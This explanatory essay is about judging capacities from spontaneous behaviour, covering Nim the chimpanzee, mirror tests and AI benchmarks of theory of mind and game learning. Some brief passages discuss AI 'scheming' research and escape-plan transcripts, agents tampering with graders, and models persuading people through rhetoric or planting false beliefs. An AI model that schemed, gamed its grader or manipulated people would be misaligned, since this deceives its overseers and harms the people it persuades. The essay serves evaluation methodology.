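Spontaneous behaviour is harder to interpret than an answer to a question. A child who says "in the basket" is answering the question of where Sally will look, but researchers have to decide for themselves what an infant's look means. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of ManyBabies projects, notes that a longer look might indicate surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Testing more infants gives a more certain estimate of the difference in looking times, but it doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

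The bear and mouse study makes Onishi and Baillargeon's result harder to rely on. Either toddlers of 18 months and over understand ignorance and a carefully designed looking test failed to detect it, or they do not, in which case it would be surprising for infants of 15 months to understand false beliefs. The study does not directly contradict the earlier result, because it used older children, a different measure and no false beliefs.

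### Nim and his teachers

Infants' looks are at least spontaneous, whatever they mean, but the signing of the chimpanzee Nim only appeared to be. The psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught Nim to use sign language in the 1970s, and he could sign whatever he liked. In *Can an ape create a sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of his combinations of two or more signs. Some signs tended to occur in particular positions. "More", for example, usually came first. Neither memorised phrases nor simple position habits seemed to explain this, which suggested that Nim was following something like a grammar.

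The team then studied videotapes of Nim with his teachers. Terrace recalls noticing, in a tape he had already watched at least a dozen times, that the teachers made the same signs as Nim about a quarter of a second before he did. Neither the teachers nor the many fluent signers who had observed Nim had realised how much he depended on his teachers' signs.

The team transcribed three and a half hours of tape from nine sessions and compared Nim with young children talking to adults.

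| Type of utterance | Nim | Children at an early stage of language |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an adult's utterance without a clear pause | 87% | 69% |
| Repeated some or all of the adult's utterance and added nothing | 39% | 18% |
| Repeated some of the adult's utterance and added something new | 7% | 21% |

The first row by itself is weak evidence against Nim, since most of what children say also follows something an adult has said. But children often build on the adult's words, which Nim mostly did not do. When he did add something, it was often a sign such as "me", "hug" or "eat", which fits almost any situation. He also interrupted his teachers, overlapping with them in about seven in ten of the utterances that the team checked for this.

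The second row slightly exaggerates the contrast, because Nim's 39% is a share of the utterances that followed a teacher's, while the children's 18% is a share of everything they said. As a share of everything Nim signed, his figure would be about 34%, still nearly twice the children's. These figures also imply that more than half of Nim's replies shared no sign with the teacher's previous utterance, so he was not always copying. But the order of his signs could no longer count as evidence of grammar, because some of it may have come from his teachers' habits.

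Terrace and colleagues found similar prompting in films of other apes. Two films of Washoe, an earlier signing chimpanzee, presented "baby in my drink" as her own creative description of a doll in a cup. In the footage, her teacher points to the doll and then to the cup, and Washoe signs in the same order. One film also includes a longer version of a conversation in which Washoe signs "time eat", and the extra footage shows her teacher making both signs just before she does. The team accepted that films are a small and selected sample, but one would expect film-makers to choose an animal's best moments.

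Nim's case is a problem for the third step of the argument, which researchers can apply only if they know that the behaviour was spontaneous. Like Clever Hans's questioners, the people cueing Nim did not know they were doing it. Open-ended behaviour can make such cues harder to notice. Pfungst could vary what Hans's questioners knew, but Nim's signing had no set questions, so the team needed a continuous record of everyone in the room.

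### Pigeons in front of a mirror

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised a test of whether animals recognise themselves. He gave chimpanzees several days with a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put dye on parts of their heads that they could not see directly. When they later saw themselves in the mirror, they touched the marks. Gallup's *Self-recognition in primates* describes self-awareness as one of the last substantive claims to human uniqueness, and Gallup took the chimpanzees' behaviour as evidence that they are self-aware too.

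The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza thought it showed no such thing. In 1981 they reported that three pigeons had passed a similar test. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness* explains that pigeons do not normally use mirrors to explore their own bodies, so the researchers trained them for about ten days. The birds learned to peck at spots stuck on parts of their bodies they could see. They also learned to turn round and peck the place where a spot had briefly appeared behind them, after seeing it in a mirror.

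In the test, each pigeon had a spot on its breast and wore a bib that covered the spot whenever the bird leaned forward to look. In front of a mirror, the pigeons bobbed and pecked towards the spot's position under the bib. Nobody had trained them to find a spot on their own bodies with a mirror, so they had combined two skills they had learned separately. The researchers concluded that people should not attribute this behaviour to a pigeon's "self-awareness". Epstein describes this and other studies in which he and Lanza trained pigeons to do things that people usually explain by thought. In one, a pigeon called Jack pecked a key marked "What color?", and another called Jill put her head through a curtain to see the colour.

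Most people would agree that three pigeons do not acquire a concept of themselves in ten days. If they are right, an animal can pass the mirror test without a self-concept, but this does not show how the chimpanzees passed. According to Nautilus, Gallup objected that the pigeon study had left out an important element of the test. Nobody had taught his chimpanzees to touch marks or to look for things in mirrors. Epstein himself accepted that the training that produces humanlike behaviour in pigeons may not be what produces it in people, and the same applies to chimpanzees.

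Spontaneity helps most in this case. Deliberate training explains the pigeons' behaviour but not the chimpanzees', so the chimpanzees' behaviour is better evidence of self-recognition. The chimpanzees may still have picked up the same two skills on their own, since they already groom their bodies and had days to learn how the mirror worked. An animal that learned to match what it saw in a mirror to places on its own body would touch the mark even if it had no richer idea of itself.

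The mirror test also illustrates why the absence of spontaneous behaviour means little. *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014) points out that monkeys and crows fail the test although they can use a mirror to find hidden objects. To pass, an animal must be able to use a mirror and also be inclined to act on its own body. An animal that recognised itself but did not care about a spot on its forehead would fail. The effect can be small even in chimpanzees. Calhoun and Thompson reported in 1988 that two chimpanzees who had not touched their marks without a mirror touched them only twice each when they had one.

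### Dots and arrows

Spontaneous, untrained behaviour can still come from a process much simpler than the capacity in question. In the dot-perspective task, adults report how many dots they can see on the walls of a pictured room, where a human figure stands facing one wall. They aren't asked about the figure, but they answer faster when all the dots are in front of it than when some are behind it. They appear to work out automatically what the figure can see, and to slow down when its view differs from their own.

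Researchers have also replaced the figure with an arrow, which cannot see anything. Gurney and colleagues report that people are again faster when all the dots are on the side the arrow points to. The difference disappears with a plain rectangle, which doesn't point anywhere. The simplest explanation is that figures and arrows both draw attention in one direction, so people take longer to notice dots on the other side.

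People may work out what the figure sees as well as follow its direction, but the faster answers are no longer much evidence that they do, because the answers would be faster whether or not they did. Gurney and colleagues accept this, and write that no widely accepted method of studying theory of mind, in children or adults, is free of such problems.

The third step of the argument holds if someone has checked for unintended prompts. What people do in the dot task cannot be a response to a question about the figure's viewpoint, because nobody asked them one. The fourth step does not necessarily follow, because removing the question rules out only one substitute for the capacity. Others remain, such as a rule about where people last saw things, or a shift of attention towards whatever an arrow points at. Researchers found the substitute in the dot task by changing the picture, which would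 have been just as informative if they had been asking people what the figure could see.

Spontaneous behaviour is better evidence of whether someone uses a capacity than of whether they have it. A father looking for his keys in the wrong room does not know he is mistaken, so he cannot ask his daughter whether she has noticed. If she could answer the question about Sally perfectly but thought about other people's mistakes only when asked, her understanding of false beliefs would not help him.

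## Benchmarks built on spontaneous and open-ended behaviour

Suppose two AI agents run a small depot. One reads incoming messages, and the other drives the van. A message says that a crate has moved from dock 2 to dock 5. To test whether the first agent keeps track of what its partner knows, an evaluator could ask it, "Does the driver know where the crate is?" Or the evaluator could ask nothing and see whether the agent tells the driver.

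### Designing a test without a question

The instructions for a test of this kind should not mention the capacity. The evaluator can tell the agent to get the day's deliveries out, but should not tell it to consider what the driver knows. Even "communicate well with your partner" is too strong a hint, because telling the driver is the behaviour under test. A less obvious hint is giving the agent a tool for sending messages when only one piece of news arrives all day, since the agent may guess that it should send the news.

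The capacity also has to affect what the agent does. If the van passes dock 5 on every trip, an agent that tracks what the driver knows has no reason to speak, so it will behave just like an agent that doesn't track what the driver knows. The evaluator therefore sets up the task so that the driver will go to dock 2 unless somebody says something.

The agent should be free to choose its actions. It might message the driver, fetch the crate itself, ask someone to move the crate back, or carry on with the paperwork. If its only options were "tell the driver" and "don't tell the driver", a guess would be right half the time, and the options themselves would prompt it to consider telling the driver.

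The setting should be one that the system cannot have seen in training, such as a depot with invented rules about who can read which noticeboard. Stories about marbles and baskets are unsuitable because they are common on the web. Finally, the test needs a control condition, such as an otherwise identical depot where the driver has already read the message. An agent that tracks the driver's knowledge will mention the crate less often there, while an agent that passes on all news will mention it just as often.

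These choices can conflict. A depot with peculiar rules may look like a test, and recent models often recognise tests. The driver's knowledge matters more when a wasted trip has worse consequences, but a warning about wasted trips is also a hint. Behaviour is also harder to score when the agent has more freedom.

In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on matched situations in November 2024. In one scenario, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the listener should say that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. The request is the same in both versions, so a model that just matches requests to actions cannot get both right. GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that did not fit what the characters believed. It had to pick from four options, so the experiment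 did not show what it would have done without them.

### The difference between need and no need

Suppose the evaluator runs the depot scenario 100 times with a driver who needs to be told the crate's new location and 100 times with a driver who already knows it. The agent volunteers the location in 60 of the first 100 runs and 45 of the second 100.

The 60% alone says little. An agent that chats about whatever it has just read might mention the crate in 60% of runs, whoever was driving. The evidence that the agent responds to what the driver knows is the difference of 15 points. Its standard error is

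√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 29 points. The agent might therefore be very sensitive to what the driver knows or hardly sensitive at all. If it were equally talkative in both conditions, a gap of 15 points or more in one direction or the other would still turn up in about 4% of such experiments. With 1,000 runs in each condition and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 19 points.

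More runs would not rule out other causes of the difference. Suppose the informed driver has written "Got it, dock 5" in the shared chat. An agent could produce the whole difference by following the rule "mention any news that nobody has mentioned yet", without keeping track of what anyone knows. A better control keeps all the words the same in both conditions. The news goes up on a board, and the driver leaves the depot either just before that or just after reading it. To respond differently, the agent has to register whether the driver was there to see the notice, which is close to what the evaluator wants to measure.

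Running the same depot a hundred times also shows only how the agent behaves in that depot. Testing the agent in a hundred different workplaces, each in both versions, would give much better evidence of a general capacity.

A cautious agent might tell the driver about the crate in all 200 runs. The difference would then be zero, even if the agent knew who had read the notice. One remedy is to limit how many messages the agent can send, so that telling people what they already know uses up messages it needs for something else.

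### Acting on what others believe

Several recent tests of theory of mind have the model act instead of answering questions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne story by giving the model a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with and letting it arrange the events. The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change things like the temperature of a minibar. For example, to make Liam falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it could bring him in while the clock is there, send him out, and then move the clock.

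Slater and colleagues wrote 120 goals, some of which involve beliefs about beliefs, and set each goal in five places, including a hotel and a military base, to make 600 tasks. They tested six models and 40 people, who did 15 tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people, but changing the setting affected its results more than theirs. The comparison is rough because the people had first passed two easy screening tasks and used a click-and-drag display instead of typed commands.

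For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal comes about and asked the models questions about it. On tasks with false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. At that ratio, a model that passed 80% of the question versions would pass about 35% of the action versions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions. Matched versions help show whether a model that fails to act has misunderstood the beliefs or has trouble planning.

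This test is open-ended, because many sequences of actions can reach a goal, but it is still prompted. The instructions list people's beliefs, so the model doesn't have to notice for itself that they matter. It could also plan using the simple rule that people think an object is wherever they last saw it.

Every model, like the people, did better at producing true beliefs than false ones, probably because producing a false belief is harder: the model has to hide something from a character. In a short summary, Slater and colleagues call this result "a modest piece of reassurance" about manipulation. But the models were following instructions in both cases, so the result does not show that they were reluctant to deceive anyone.

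*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the depot example. It consists of 300 tasks in which several agents share a simulated house and a common goal. Each agent receives private facts, such as which rooms it cannot enter or which object it has to find. Nobody tells the agents whom to inform, what to say or when, and in some tasks they can send only a few messages. A task counts as solved if the objects end up in the right state. The researchers ask the agents what their partners know only after the task is over, so the questions cannot prompt them to consider this while they work. When the agents do consider one another's knowledge, they therefore do so largely spontaneously, although a limit on messages hints that communication matters.

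Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues ran it with every private fact shared among all the agents. If the agents still failed, the problem was navigation or handling objects, so the researchers rejected the task. This control is useful, but sharing the facts removes the need to plan messages and wait for replies as well as the need to think about other minds. Agents that fail only when the facts are private might be failing at any of the three.

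Seven models attempted each task three times. On the harder half of the benchmark, no model solved any task on all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge. The researchers traced 93% of a sample of failures to problems such as withholding information or ignoring what a partner could not do.

The score of zero overstates the failure. Gemini Pro succeeded in 6.7% of its individual attempts at the hard tasks. If all the tasks were equally difficult for it, it would solve a given task three times in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. Juneja and colleagues also designed the hard tasks to defeat current models, by giving the program that wrote them mostly examples that leading models had failed. The zero therefore does not show how often agents would fail in ordinary cooperation.

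The table gives average results for four of the models on both halves.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Questions right, standard tasks | Hard tasks solved | Questions right, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. That fits the results on the hard tasks, but on the standard tasks both Gemini models solved tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. The models may have used knowledge that they could not report, or some of the tasks may not have required it.

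### Persuading without reading minds

A system that can act freely also has more ways to succeed without the capacity being measured. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders try to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target at first prefers proposal C because it is missing four of the nine relevant facts. If it knew all nine, it would choose B. To get it to choose A, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others, so an agent that reveals everything will fail.

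The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, and had to find out through conversation in the other. The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only in response to facts. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did very well when it could see this information, but no better than chance when it had to discover it. People did moderately well in both conditions.

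The researchers then replaced the program with people, first playing the same role and later judging by their own values. o3 persuaded these targets more often than human persuaders did, but the advantage was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued. It seems more likely that o3 relied on rhetoric, which had no effect on the program, than that it was good at working out what people think. An evaluator who had watched only the conversations with people might have credited it with that ability.

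Some tests said to measure the use of theory of mind do not require the model to act. In *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a profile of a speaker's beliefs, desires, trust and other states, and chooses which of four continuations of a conversation fits it. Most of the 14 models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro got about 83% right. Yadav and colleagues call this functional theory of mind, but the model only answers a question that lists all the mental states it needs to consider.

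### Games without instructions

Models' training data includes a great deal of text about people informing and misleading one another, so all of these social tests are at least partly familiar to them. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how systems learn in unfamiliar environments. It consists of simple visual games with no stated rules or aim. The player has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning by trying actions and watching what changes. Later levels of a game add new elements to the same mechanics.

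The foundation had previously used fixed puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, explains that even carefully made puzzle sets can lose their value as developers train models on more material aimed at them. The new benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns, so the score depends on how many actions it takes. According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent earns full credit for a level if it matches the number of actions that first-time human players needed, up to 15% extra if it needs fewer, partial credit if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish.

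The first two scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the others from its *Results*, which lists scores up to 20 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
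| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard one, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in the other, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

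Some of the earlier low scores understated what the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Trouble with images may also have lowered scores. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers imitated five of the games using short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. Some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so the researchers could not reproduce the games exactly, and the text versions may have been easier in other ways too.

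The recent high scores are good evidence that these models can work out the rules of small games they have not seen. The scored games are not the public ones, so a model can't rely on remembering posted solutions. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it doesn't seem to be trying everything until something works. The human figures come from roughly 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

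It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond such games. The best score rose from about 30% to almost 100% in under six weeks. Models may have become better at learning in general, or developers may have trained them on many similar games. New games of this type still have levels, a limited set of actions and a hidden aim, so a system with enough practice would know what to look for. It would still be learning the rules of a new game, but its success would be weaker evidence that it could learn any unfamiliar skill.

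Whoever built the system may also have supplied some of the method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. If Frieder's design supplies that procedure, the score shows what the whole system can do, but not that the model would have come up with the procedure itself.

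ARC-AGI-3 lets the player explore freely, but an agent in a game has good reason to look for a way to win, even if it isn't told what counts as winning. ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics and goals as "closed-ended" and says that the results do not prove general intelligence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a successor in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

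A system cannot use stored answers to play an unfamiliar game, but it may still rely on habits learned from human text. Some researchers have proposed controlling what the system learns before it is tested.

In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test of this kind for consciousness. A chatbot's claim to have feelings is weak evidence, because people often make such claims in the text it trained on. They therefore proposed keeping a system away from human talk about consciousness and seeing how readily it grasped the idea. The easier questions test whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts, or whether it can make sense of two people swapping bodies. At the hardest level, it has to come up with the idea of inner experience by itself. They meant a pass to be enough to show consciousness but not necessary, since a baby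 would fail.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test for scientific discovery. As the *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026, he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

A pass on Hassabis's test would be much easier to interpret than one on Schneider's. Physicists can check the equations, and if nothing later than 1911 has leaked into the training data, the system cannot be repeating them. Nobody has a comparable way to check a report of inner experience. A program that monitored its own camera might have access to the label "red" but not to the calculations behind it. It might then report that red has a quality it can't describe further, without having learned this from people. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program would be conscious.

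Evaluators could still give the system a lot of help on Hassabis's test. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws. Asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would give the system a problem that Einstein had to recognise for himself. If the system produced thousands of theories, physicists who knew the answer could pick out the right one, so the system should have to choose its own best theory.

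The main practical obstacle is a shortage of data. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained Ranke-4B, a family of small language models for historical research, entirely on historical texts. The earliest cutoff is 1913. Each model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion. If a model this small failed to derive general relativity, we would learn very little about what a larger one could do. Text written by modern models could make up the shortage, but it would introduce knowledge from after the cutoff.

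Schneider's test needs a different kind of filter, because people describe inner experience in novels, letters and medical notes from every period. If 1% of ten billion passages touch on it and a filter removes 99.9% of those, the system would still train on 100,000 of them. Real filters may do far worse, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they tried filters on reworded test problems. Removing every mention of pain, dreams and points of view might also leave too little language for the system to hold the conversation. Nobody appears to have run either test in full on a capable system.

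### Imitation

Most evaluators cannot control training data so strictly, and ordinary training text is full of people volunteering news and correcting one another's mistakes. A model that does the same may be imitating that text.

A good control condition answers part of this objection. Imitating scenes in which colleagues share news would lead an agent to tell the driver about the crate, but would not by itself lead it to say less when the driver had just read the notice. A model could learn this contrast from text too, because people don't usually tell each other what they both know. But to apply it in a hundred invented workplaces, the model would need a general way to infer what people need to hear from what they have seen. Such a model would have much of theory of mind as defined by its results, but the test would not show whether it had the particular inner process that another definition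 might require.

Imitation is harder to rule out in tests for consciousness. An evaluator can easily set up a depot where repeating the usual script would be a mistake, but it is hard to think of a situation where talking like a conscious being would give the wrong answer.

### Scoring free behaviour

The depot agent might drive to dock 5 itself, ask someone else to warn the driver, or write "the crate has moved" without saying where. An evaluator who decides what counts after seeing the runs could make almost any agent look considerate. The evaluator should therefore fix the scoring rule before the runs, and the grader should not know which condition a run came from.

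The second precaution matters because unequal grading errors can create a difference in scores even when the agent behaves the same way in both conditions. Suppose a grader wrongly gives credit in 10% of the runs where the agent volunteered nothing. If this happens equally in both conditions, the scores become 64% and 50.5%, and the difference shrinks from 15 points to 13.5, which makes it harder to detect. If it happens only when the driver needs the news, the scores become 64% and 45%, and the difference grows to 19 points.

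EnactToM and ARC-AGI-3 avoid much of this by scoring the result, such as where the objects are at the end. But an agent can then earn credit through luck, or get none for a sensible attempt that fails. Scoring the result also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the grader.

### Striking transcripts

People who review records of spontaneous behaviour tend to remember the most humanlike parts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. It argues that both fields have attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "baby in my drink", the phrase was persuasive evidence of language until somebody checked what her teacher was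 doing. Similarly, a transcript in which a model seems to plot against its developers needs to be compared with runs in which the model had no reason to plot.

A striking transcript is also hard to assess without knowing how many runs were done. Suppose a model produces text that looks like an escape plan in one run in 1,000, purely through random variation in its wording. An evaluator who does 5,000 runs has a 99% chance of finding at least one example, and readers who see only that example cannot tell how rare it was.

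ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra quotes notes the model kept during its games, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The notes suggest it kept an accurate record of the game. But they are selected examples, and the comparison of action counts across all the levels the model completed is much better evidence that it had worked out the rules.

Transcripts are still worth reading. Terrace rewatched a tape and discovered how much Nim's teachers were prompting him, which nobody had thought to count before. When the act itself is the achievement, such as breaking into a secure computer, a single transcript can also prove that a system can do it, but it is much weaker evidence of why the system did it.

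### When nothing happens

An agent that doesn't mention the crate may not have noticed that the driver needed to know about it, or it may have noticed but thought its job was only to read messages. Developers often train models to stick to their instructions, which could make them volunteer less information.

Evaluators can partly separate these explanations by running fresh copies of the agent with added prompts. They might ask some copies what the driver knows and tell others that helping the driver is part of the job. If the agent does well with either prompt, it probably stayed silent because it wasn't inclined to speak or didn't apply what it could work out. o3's failure to persuade the program may have had partly the same cause, since it used the target's knowledge and values well when it could see them. Moore and colleagues attribute the failure to difficulty planning several steps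 ahead, but o3 might also have been poor at asking questions or not have thought to ask them.

If an agent still fails with these prompts, that is better evidence that it lacks the capacity. But the failure may still come from the software around the agent. If the depot agent loses its record of who was in the room each time it sends a message, it will fail to track what the driver has seen, even if it could have done so with its memory intact.

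## How to tell the capacity from a substitute

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have some capacity, and the model then passes a test of it. Under Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds by the probability of a pass with the capacity, divided by the probability of a pass without it. If systems with the capacity pass 90% of the time and systems without it pass 60% of the time, even odds become 1.5 to 1, and the evaluator's belief rises from 50% to 60%. If systems without the capacity pass only 5% of the time, the odds become 18 to 1, and belief rises to about 95%.

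The second test is no harder for a system that has the capacity, but it is more informative because nearly all the substitutes fail it. Evaluators can get closer to such a test by altering the task, removing information that the capacity depends on, or examining the processes inside the system.

### Altering the task and taking information away

Suppose the evaluator suspects that a model remembers the answers to the twenty sums. To test this, the evaluator can change 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, as in Harding and Sharadin's check, because a model that has memorised only the twenty answers has none for the new sum. Reordering the sums would not help, because a model that adds and a model that remembers would both still get them right.

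A transfer test switches to another kind of task that needs the same capacity, such as totalling a café bill. A cue in the layout of the original sums is unlikely to appear on the bill. Muchovej and colleagues ran a transfer test when they switched from fruit to films.

A model that passes both tests might still be using a table of every sum of two numbers below 100, so the evaluator would have to test larger numbers too. An altered test rules out only the substitutes that fail it, so the evaluator has to think of possible substitutes before choosing what to alter.

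Removing information from a question requires less foresight, because the evaluator doesn't have to know where else the answer could come from. If the evaluator covers the second number in an addition problem and the model still answers 57, it cannot have found the answer by adding. Researchers used the same reasoning when they removed the images from image benchmarks.

A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. It shows that the model used the second number, but perhaps only part of it. A model that used only the last digits would also do badly with the number covered. Replacing the number can reveal this. If 34 becomes 44, the last digits stay the same, so this model's answer should stay the same too, although the correct answer is now 67.

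### Failures that mislead

A system can also fail an altered test for reasons unrelated to the capacity. Suppose 95% of systems without the capacity fail the test, and 10% of systems with it do. If we start out 50% confident that a system has the capacity, a failure should lower our confidence to about 10%. But if the alteration adds some other difficulty that makes half of the capable systems fail, a failure should lower our confidence only to about 34%.

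Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers readily accept that a model may pass a test without the capacity, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having it. A task demand that people hardly notice can be a serious obstacle for a model. Millière and Rathkopf see the tendency to overlook such obstacles as a form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of holding models to human standards without good reason.

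For example, a model that has learned English grammar should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can measure the two probabilities directly, or they can ask the model which word is more likely to come next. The question also tests whether the model can report its probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models, all of them now old. Measuring the probabilities directly generally gave equal or better results. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the model's probabilities. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

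Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty", where each verb has to match a distant subject. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The second comparison is fairer even if the examples taught the models something, because the training may have taught the people something too.

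It can be hard to tell whether a difficulty is unrelated to the capacity. In one type of analogy puzzle, ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models had no general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar list, which models did badly unless they could run code.

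The reply is plausible, but it needs its own test, because an evaluator could excuse almost any failure by naming some other skill that the item requires. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a counting tool, or once someone numbers the letters, counting was the obstacle. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

Some failures come from too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a sentence repeatedly before it answers. In one sentence, someone tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks". An evaluator who allowed only a few rounds would have concluded that the model could not work out the answer.

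### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued from reasoning models' failures that the models lacked a capacity. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. They used puzzles rather than school and competition mathematics because the mathematics may be in the models' training data.

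In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

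Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at about seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limits. Giving them the full procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises to harder problems.

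*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blames the models' failures on the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move, and one stopped partway, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, four models did very well, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

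Lawsen was right about the impossible crossings, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen estimated that the models would not run out of room until 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255 for eight disks. These models made mistakes, whereas a model that was only saving space would have stopped writing.

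The program is not good evidence of reasoning either. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are widely available online, so a model could write one from memory, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. Lawsen's altered task removed a difficulty unrelated to reasoning, but it also made it easier for a model to use memory instead of reasoning.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each Tower of Hanoi answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. It did much better on River Crossing when they used only solvable puzzles. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The difficulty of these puzzles therefore did not depend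 on size alone.

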